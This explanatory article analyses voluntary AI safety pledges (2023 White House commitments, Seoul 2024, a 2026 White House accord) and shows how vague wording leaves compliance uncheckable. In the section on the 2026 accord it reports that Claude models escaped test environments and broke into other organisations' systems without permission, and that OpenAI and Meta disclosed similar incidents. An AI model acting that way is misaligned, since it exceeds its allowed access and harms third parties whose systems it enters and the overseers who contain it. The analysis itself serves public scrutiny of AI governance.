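# Vague voluntary AI safety commitments and the difficulty of holding developers to them

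## The pledges AI companies have made to governments

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies, often made to a government, about how they will test, protect and describe their models. Breaking one carries no legal penalty in itself. The US government collected the first major set in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments collected another in May 2024, and six American companies signed a further accord at the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Most of the promises concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, though each pledge defines them differently.

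A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes to an outside party, usually in public. If the company breaks a promise to a government, the government can complain but can't sue on the basis of the promise alone. A law, by contrast, applies to every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 provides that a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a set of safety rules, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced models. A contract covers only the parties who agreed to it, but either can sue if the other fails to perform. An internal policy covers a company's own staff, and the managers who wrote it can change it.

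Governments have reasons to accept such promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment, pursue aims other than limiting their legal exposure, and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. But because companies face no penalty for breaking these commitments, a company can sign and then do only part of what it promised, or nothing, or something that no outsider can verify. Even a well-meaning company may struggle, since a voluntary measure is less likely than a binding one to change the suppliers and markets the company depends on.

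### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden brought seven companies to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, Ayyub and Shakil reported for Reuters in *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*.

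Under safety, the companies promised:

1. to red-team their models, using both insiders and outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security;
2. to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

Under security:

3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
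4. to give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws.

Under trust:

5. to develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks;
6. to report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
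8. to develop and deploy frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Several terms in this list recur in almost every later pledge. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), explains it as simulating attacks or misuse so as to work out how to prevent them, and notes that many AI companies already did this when they signed. A tester might, for instance, pose as a would-be poisoner and see how much help the model gives. The longer text of the pledge, which the White House published under the same title as the fact sheet, names the areas that deserve significant attention:

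- biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
- the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- what a model can do once it has tools, including control of physical equipment;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

For every major public release within the pledge's scope, the companies also promised to draw on independent experts.

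Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards, so the third promise deals with them separately from ordinary computer security. The signatories agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property by restricting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing and working with the weights in a suitably secure environment.

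The sixth promise concerns the document a developer publishes about a model, which most developers call a model card and some call a system card. Under the 2023 text, it should include the safety evaluations the company ran, significant limits on performance, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company may hold back details of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. These documents have grown since then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has chapters on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, weapons risks and cybersecurity, along with testing by outside organisations.

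The pledge is also limited in scope and duration. In the July 2023 version, the promises that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that signed in September, Wang and colleagues report, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model the company itself had produced. The signatories said they intended to keep their promises until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The Biden administration presented the pledges as a first step toward binding rules and announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order on AI. President Trump later rescinded that order, but nobody revoked the companies' pledges.

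### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next large pledge came out of a series of international summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in May 2024. On the second summit's opening day, 21 May, the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI from the United States. The total rose to twenty on 7 February 2025 when, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), four more companies joined: Nvidia, the coding-model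 developer Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

Where the White House text lists activities, the Seoul text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is organised around outcomes that the companies undertake to achieve. There are three:

- The companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks when they develop and deploy frontier models.
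- They are accountable for doing so safely.
- Their approach is "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

Most of the detailed commitments concern risk management. Each company agrees to assess the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. It promises to describe the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds and the procedure it intends to follow if a model reaches them. The company also makes a pause commitment, which is a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

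On accountability, the companies agree to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the pledge, and to keep their internal governance under review. On transparency, they agree to publish information about how they implement the pledge, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agree to share more detailed information with trusted parties, such as their home governments, as appropriate, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess the models and whether the companies follow their own rules.

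The Seoul signatories also affirmed a set of current best practices that matches the eight White House promises almost item by item, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. So companies such as Naver and Zhipu.ai, which had not signed the White House promises, agreed to much the same list.

Unlike earlier pledges, this one committed each signatory to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by a set date, the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Reactions at the time were mostly warm, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) collects more than a dozen of them, many from the signatories' own executives. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that the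 pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 it counted twelve companies with a framework. The three best-known frameworks were all published before the Seoul pledge, the most recent four days before it.

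Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023 and has revised it many times since (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now involves publishing detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from the company's deployed models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which began as a beta in December 2023, describes how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), first published on 17 May 2024, sets out protocols for detecting when a model reaches a capability level that could lead to severe harm, and for having safeguards ready when it does.

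All three depend on thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. To set one, a company usually starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out a plausible way a model could contribute to it. It then defines the threshold as the capabilities the model would need to do so. Tests during development and before release show whether a model is getting close. According to METR, companies most often consider help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

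In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's thresholds, also in force in 2025, have two levels, "High" and "Critical". Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches "High" in some area, it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk of severe harm. "Critical" is the level for capabilities that create a new kind of threat without ready precedent. For a model that reaches it, the company requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans a release.

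OpenAI has had to apply the upper level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capability in its forthcoming model Astra. This is a weaker finding than that Astra had the capability. Tests against a threshold often leave some doubt, and people at the company have to decide what to do about it.

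A framework is an internal policy, as defined earlier, because the company writes it and can revise it. In the Seoul pledge, companies also promised governments that they would have such a policy, that it would cover certain subjects, and that they would follow it. Laws have since begun to require some of the same material, and at least one company addresses those legal requirements in a separate document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework still covers, among other things, practices that go beyond what the law requires.

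An outsider checking on a signatory can therefore consult the pledge itself, the company's framework if it has published one, and the model cards for its releases. The company writes all of these except the pledge. Wang and colleagues found that the White House set up no mechanism in 2023 to monitor the signatories, and only one of its eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publishing the relevant information. Yet supporters of the pledges expected them to make companies easier to judge. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, predicted in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would help the public decide whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. That depends on whether anyone can tell if a company has kept a promise it says it has kept, which the signing ceremonies left unresolved.

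## How the wording leaves compliance open

A promise is checkable if two informed people with the same evidence would reach the same verdict on whether the promiser kept it. Suppose a landlord promises in a lease that a registered engineer will service the boiler to the manufacturer's specification by 1 October each year, that the tenant will get the engineer's certificate, and that the rent will drop by £50 for every week of delay. On 2 October, the landlord and tenant will agree about whether the landlord has kept the promise. If the lease had only committed the landlord to "supporting tenants' comfort", they could look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether the landlord had complied.

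The boiler promise contains seven things:

1. who acts (the landlord, through a registered engineer);
2. what they do (service it);
3. to what (the boiler);
4. to what standard (the manufacturer's specification);
5. by when (1 October each year);
6. shown by what evidence (the certificate);
7. with what consequence if they fail (the lower rent).

The tenant could judge the landlord even without the rent reduction, which is there to give the landlord a reason to care about the verdict. Voluntary commitments carry no legal penalty by definition, but a pledge could still include a milder consequence, such as a public notice that a company has fallen behind or removal from the list of signatories.

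Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. They think the 2023 White House commitments often do neither, and that they give no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough.

### Three promises from 2023

In one sentence of the White House's seventh promise, on societal risks, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and managing the risks of AI proactively. (Trust and safety teams deal with harmful uses of a company's products, such as fraud or harassment.) The table compares two items from that list with the promise to protect model weights.

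| | Trust and safety teams | Children | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company | The company | The company |
| What it does | "Empowers" them | "Protects" them | Limits access, runs an insider-threat programme, keeps the weights somewhere secure |
| To what | Its own teams | Children, without saying which | Unreleased weights |
| To what standard | Missing | Missing | Partial: access only for staff whose jobs need it |
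| By when | Start date only | Start date only | Start date only |
| Evidence | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Consequence | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The start date comes from the White House's announcement that the companies had chosen to take on the commitments immediately. A start date may be enough for a continuing duty like protecting children, but it doesn't establish when a company should first report on what it has done.

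"Empowering" is the harder word to interpret, because it could mean hiring more people, giving the team a bigger budget, or letting it block a product launch. A company could claim to have kept the promise if it doubled the size of the team but ignored its advice, or if it halved the team but gave it a veto. Two people who knew all the facts about either company could still disagree about whether it had kept the promise, because they could interpret the word differently.

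It isn't clear which children the companies mean by "protecting children". They could mean children who use the product, children whom other people harm with it (by making abusive images, for example), or children whose personal data ended up in the training set. It is also unclear how much protection is enough. A company with a single content filter would be keeping the promise on a generous reading, but if one child came to serious harm, the same company would be breaking it on a strict reading.

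Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to grade the signatories. They took their questions word for word from the pledge, so one was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and they left "empowers" undefined. When scorers disagreed, the researchers wrote more specific criteria to settle the disagreements. They wrote questions for the first four items in the sentence but none for the last, about managing the risks of AI proactively.

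The promise to protect model weights is much easier to check. An inspector with access to the company could quickly find out whether it has an insider-threat programme. But the inspector couldn't determine whether the storage is secure enough, because the companies didn't specify which attackers they meant to keep out. Precautions that would stop a disgruntled employee might not slow down a foreign intelligence service.

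The companies also never promised to publish evidence about their weight security, so an inspector would need their permission to check it. A detailed account of a company's defences would be useful to a thief, and Wang and colleagues accept that security concerns may keep companies from disclosing more. But they think companies could probably reveal somewhat more without weakening their security. Confirming that an insider-threat programme exists, for instance, would give away very little. The signatories scored worse on their weight-security promise than on any other, and outsiders can't tell how much of that is due to poor security and how much to a lack of disclosure.

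### Which models and which companies

A clause with a clear verb and a clear standard may still not apply to a given model. In July 2023, the promises about particular models, such as the promise to red-team them, covered only models that beat "the current industry frontier." In September, a model had to beat only the company's own best model to be covered.

To see the difference, imagine that a single number could measure a model's overall power. On the day of signing, the industry's best model scores 100 and the best model from a company that trails the frontier scores 60. The trailing company then releases three models while its rivals keep moving ahead:

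| Trailing company's new model | Its previous best | Industry's best at the time | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | 110 | Not covered | Covered |
| 95 | 75 | 130 | Not covered | Covered |
| 120 | 95 | 150 | Not covered | Covered |

Under the July text, this company could keep its promise to red-team without ever red-teaming a model, as long as it stayed behind the industry leader. Yet its third model is more powerful than the one that led the industry on the day of signing, which everyone then thought was worth worrying about. A model's ability to help somebody build a weapon doesn't depend on how it ranks against its rivals.

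The July column depends on reading "current" as the day of each release. If "current" means the day of signing, the bar stays at 100 and the third model is covered after all. The examples in the text, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, support the day of signing, while the phrase "industry frontier" suggests a bar that moves. A company deciding whether to pay for a round of red-teaming could defend either reading.

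The September text closes the gap for companies that trail their competitors, but not for new models that are no more powerful than their developer's best. If the same company follows its 120 with a cheaper model that scores 110, the promises about particular models don't apply to the new model, however many people use it. Both versions also use the phrase "overall more powerful" but give no way to measure it, so a model that is unusually good at biology and mediocre at everything else might never qualify.

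The White House also gave every signatory the same eight promises, though their businesses were quite different. OpenAI trained frontier models, while Palantir mainly sold data-analysis software and Scale AI mainly prepared training data for other developers. Wang and colleagues single out protecting model weights as a duty that seems inappropriate for companies that largely don't develop models. The managers of such a company can say they have kept the promise because no unreleased weights have leaked, while a critic can say they have broken it because they have no insider-threat programme to guard weights. Palantir and Scale AI both scored zero on this promise, but a company could get that score either by being careless or by having almost nothing to guard.

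One proposed remedy is to write commitments for particular companies, or for one layer of the AI supply chain, and to list the companies in that layer. For example, a business that prepares data would make commitments about data, and one that trains models would make commitments about model weights.

### The White House accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed at the White House, is far shorter than the 2023 commitments. President Trump posted it on Truth Social on 29 September 2026, after meeting technology executives over lunch. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term the same day. The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is taken up by the signatures of Trump, Dario Amodei of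 Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

The signatories had reasons to want a written agreement. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

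The text has the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It opens with the belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and goes on to four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes them at length. In summary:

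1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning how far they behave as their developers want. The controls run during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
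3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with bookkeepers, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. The design improves on what AI companies promised in 2023, when they committed to involving outside experts in testing models but not to having anyone check their own controls.

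The third layer is difficult for an outsider to use to judge a company. It is clear who acts (each company), what the company does (it works with an independent auditor) and what the auditor examines (the controls, monitoring and detection). But the standard is whether these are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designed a filter to catch half of all requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter caught half, an auditor could honestly report that it operates as intended.

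The layer sets no date for a first audit. The findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves publishing them. The accord names no auditors either, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. An "independent" auditor could be a firm that the company chooses, pays and can dismiss. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but the law sets standards for those audits.

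The wording on hacking is the firmest in the document. If a signatory's model breaks into another company's computers during a test, the signatory has plainly failed to ensure that it wouldn't, and the victim can supply the evidence. Someone could still quibble over "unintended", but that word leaves much less room for argument than "empowering".

### "Believe", "should" and "will"

Even the firm parts of the accord are qualified by the words that introduce them, "we believe each company should implement". Connor Martin centres his critique on this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026). Martin was deputy director of the government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, the agreements that committee negotiates with private companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable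 and enforceable. According to Martin, any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because nobody could show a statement worded that way to be false. For example, a company that never hires an auditor can still truthfully say it believes companies should hire one.

Martin found "will" only at the end of the document, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety. An outsider could roughly check whether they do, although "regularly" might mean every week or every other year. The promise may also have some legal value to the companies. Competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves, and Amodei had called earlier that month for the government to waive those restrictions so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. Martin thinks people could plausibly take Trump's signature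 as a signal that federal enforcers would not act against such cooperation, though it is unclear whether Trump meant it as one.

Martin read the accord as an expression of belief, but within two days of the signing others had read it more strongly. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and in Mascellino's summary they committed to the steps regardless. The Free Press Journal reported that the document "mandates" the four layers, which is too strong for a text built on "should". The choice between Martin's reading and Mascellino's is closer. If the companies did commit to the four layers whether or not Congress acts, a signatory that never appointed an auditor would have broken its word in the ordinary sense, but without a deadline it could always reply that it simply had not done so yet.

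Martin also objects that, even if the executives sincerely want to slow down and work on safety, shifting staff and computing power to safety pays only if extra spending on it brings in at least as much as extra spending on more capable models. Martin cites Reuters figures from Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which show an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. Nothing in the accord changes that calculation, and better drafting wouldn't change it much, since a precisely worded promise can be just as expensive to keep. But precise wording would make it harder to break the promise without anyone noticing.

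### Reactions, and what has happened since

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters it would work because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and because the companies would police each other. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the document more modestly as a "statement of principles" that sets out expectations. Scribner, Mills and Curi report both remarks in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026), along with Zuckerberg's account that the company leaders drafted the principles themselves.

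Zuckerberg said the idea behind the accord was "that this is a start," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One critic, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

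Londoño sees the accord as a path toward a standard, while Martin sees it as a set of sensible ideas that others still have to make enforceable. Their views differ less than their headlines do, because in both the accord's value depends on what the signatories and the government do next.

The government's first steps were about personnel. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement within days and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. News came on 4 October of a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces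 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Its purpose is to lead American AI efforts, according to Clark (2026) in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*. This is a much broader job than checking whether six companies have hired auditors.

It is harder to establish what the companies have done, partly because of the wording. Whether or not a signatory appointed an auditor in October, it could have told nobody and still met the four layers' terms on public disclosure. It is also hard to know what to credit to the accord because, as Rugaber and colleagues note, the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had already committed to them. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, which would have looked like an early success for the accord if it had happened two days later. Wang and colleagues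 had the same difficulty with the 2023 promises and recommended that companies report what they changed because of a pledge.

Several of the signatories have since signed another pledge. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with Microsoft, agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on the responsible development of AI, as LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. They are separate from the accord and do not supply the dates and standards it lacks.

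### The case for loose wording

There are good arguments for writing pledges this way, and they explain some of the gaps.

One reason for vague wording is speed. Negotiating a detailed text takes time, and AI may have changed before the negotiators finish. Duball recounts that Johnson made a similar point on the day of the accord, telling reporters that the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report from a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus had proved elusive. Congress had passed nothing to take their place, but six competitors and a president were able to sign a one-page accord.

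Loose wording also brings in more companies. The 2023 commitments grew from seven signatories to sixteen, and Adobe, Nvidia and Palantir would probably not all have accepted a strict set of rules written for OpenAI. A loose promise from most of the industry may do more good than a strict one from three companies, particularly if the companies that stay out are the careless ones.

The argument for leaving methods open is even stronger. In July 2023 nobody had a settled technique for marking AI-generated images in a way that would survive editing, so the companies promised to work with standards bodies toward a technical framework. If the White House had written a particular watermark into the pledge, the signatories might still be using it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar defence of the accord to Rugaber and colleagues, saying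 that companies need room to innovate in safety and security as well as in capability. Even Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 wording, consider this freedom to experiment an advantage of voluntary measures.

All this explains fairly well two of the seven items, what the company does and to what standard. It would be a mistake for a pledge to dictate how to test a model for some danger when nobody yet knows the best way to do it.

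It is a much weaker defence of the others. A company can experiment with five ways of protecting children and still publish, by a fixed date, which five it tried and what happened. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish a transparency report, six months after signing, that covers each commitment in turn. Companies would still choose their own methods. The report would take some staff time and might embarrass a company that had nothing to put in it, but defenders of loose wording don't usually raise those objections.

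Wanting more signatories doesn't justify giving them all identical duties either, because the White House could have kept all sixteen companies and asked model developers for different promises than the rest. Secrecy also explains less than it seems to. A company has good reason not to publish the details of how it guards its weights, but it could show those details to an outside inspector in confidence and publish only the verdict.

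Speed might excuse the vagueness of the July 2023 commitments, which were a first attempt. It is a weaker excuse for the accord, which came three years later and was, Martin found, less detailed. In 2024, the White House also obtained voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, and Wang and colleagues found that these followed some of their own recommendations. The narrower subject probably made precision easier, but the example still suggests that companies will sign more specific voluntary commitments.

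The best defence of the accord is the one sentence with "will" in it. If the companies do meet and agree on standards, they could supply what the third layer lacks, and an auditor could then measure controls against something besides the company's own intentions. Zuckerberg would then be right to call the accord a "start". But the accord sets no date for the first standard and leaves the companies to write it themselves.

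## How the Seoul commitments let each company set its own limits

The Seoul commitments are far more detailed than the 2026 accord. Their eight numbered paragraphs cover testing, thresholds, safeguards and transparency, and include a promise to stop. But each company makes the judgement at nearly every step. It sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether its remedy is good enough.

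### Who decides at each step

The signatories first promise to assess the risks of their frontier models, which the UK government's text of the pledge defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company a few months behind the leaders could argue that it has none, much as it could under the July 2023 White House text.

Each company also chooses which risks to assess, because the pledge covers "severe risks" without listing any. According to METR, Google DeepMind's published framework includes harmful manipulation, while Meta's leaves out the automation of AI research. Cohere concentrates on dangers such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Cohere rejects radiological and nuclear risks,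 as well as those from models that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considers research on them still immature. A critic who thinks these are among the most severe risks has no list in the pledge to hold Cohere to.

Outside evaluators and governments can contribute to an assessment, though the company needs to consider their results only "as appropriate".

Each company also agrees to set thresholds, the levels at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The text doesn't specify who decides this. The law firm Freshfields' summary for clients, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, describes a risk as intolerable when the company itself deems it so. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. It also has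 to give specific examples of situations that would cross its thresholds.

A note at the end of the pledge adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This comes close to requiring a checkable clause, but it leaves open who should be able to make the assessment. A company could comply with a test that only its own staff can run.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Under the companies' pledge, their own thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined, which could include an agreement on shared thresholds. Until governments conclude one, each company has to respect only the threshold it sets for itself, whether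 that is a number or a phrase.

The company then explains how it will choose and apply safeguards. It may continue developing and deploying a model only if the company itself assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

The promise to stop applies "in the extreme", when safeguards "cannot be applied" to keep risks below the thresholds. This is hard to establish, because repeated failures of one filter don't show that every possible filter would fail. Managers who sincerely believe that another month of engineering will fix the problem can keep developing the model without breaking the promise. They can also change the threshold, because the pledge allows a company's approach to evolve as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons.

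### What a company may keep back

The companies promise to be open about how they carry out these commitments, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves unclear whether that qualifier applies to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, a company could withhold anything whose publication would raise risk even slightly.

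Suppose a company finds that its safeguards against questions about weapons fail on one request in twenty. Publishing that figure would help customers and researchers, but it would also help attackers, and rivals would quote it to the company's customers. The pledge leaves the company to weigh the public benefit against these drawbacks, even though it stands to lose business by publishing.

Some exception is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how a company weighed disclosure without seeing the information it withheld. Companies promise to share such details privately with governments and other trusted parties only "as appropriate", and the pledge gives governments no power to overrule a company's decision. Companies also don't promise to say when they have used the exception, so a gap in a company's report could mean that it is protecting a secret or that it never ran the test.

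Each company must also explain "how, if at all," it involves outsiders in its assessments, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. Outsiders who do take part have little protection if their findings are unfavorable. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies with a framework had promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

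### Who published a framework, and when

Only the promise to publish a framework has a deadline. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. When the UK government announced the pledge, it said the companies would also release their thresholds before the summit.

This is the easiest Seoul promise to check. The record below combines the dates in the two earlier lists of signatories with the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks what each company has published.

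| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the pledge | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one after signing in May 2024 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Signed in February 2025 and have a framework | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
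| Signed in May 2024 and had no framework | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Signed in February 2025 and had no framework | MiniMax, 01.ai |

The six companies in the second row probably met the deadline or came close. The Midas Project, a campaign group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the summit opened. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the group found six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Ten companies therefore received at least partial credit, and the same number of original signatories later appeared on METR's list with a framework.

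Some companies published a document but still didn't get full marks. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), The Midas Project found that most of the companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to deliver some part of what they promised.

Even when a promise has a deadline, people can disagree about whether a company kept it. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR distinguishes both from the companies that published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by then.

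xAI's case turns on whether a draft is a framework. Stelling and colleagues include xAI among the companies that kept the promise to publish. On a stricter view, a company has no framework until it adopts one, and xAI was six months late. The delay mattered because the draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and the final version in August left those thresholds out.

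Two of the companies without a framework have since released strong models. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covered evidence up to 3 June, still recommended that Mistral publish one. In October, Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, which it describes as its most capable model and the best open model for critical business tasks, including cybersecurity. The company made its latest model available to download on 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

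Mistral's managers reject much of the thinking behind frameworks. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). When the company replied to the July review in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that businesses can adapt open models and build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

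This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but Mistral could make it and still publish a framework. If anything, open release makes a threshold more important, because a developer can't recall model weights once other people have downloaded them. A customer who wants to misuse the model won't build in the controls that Mistral has in mind.

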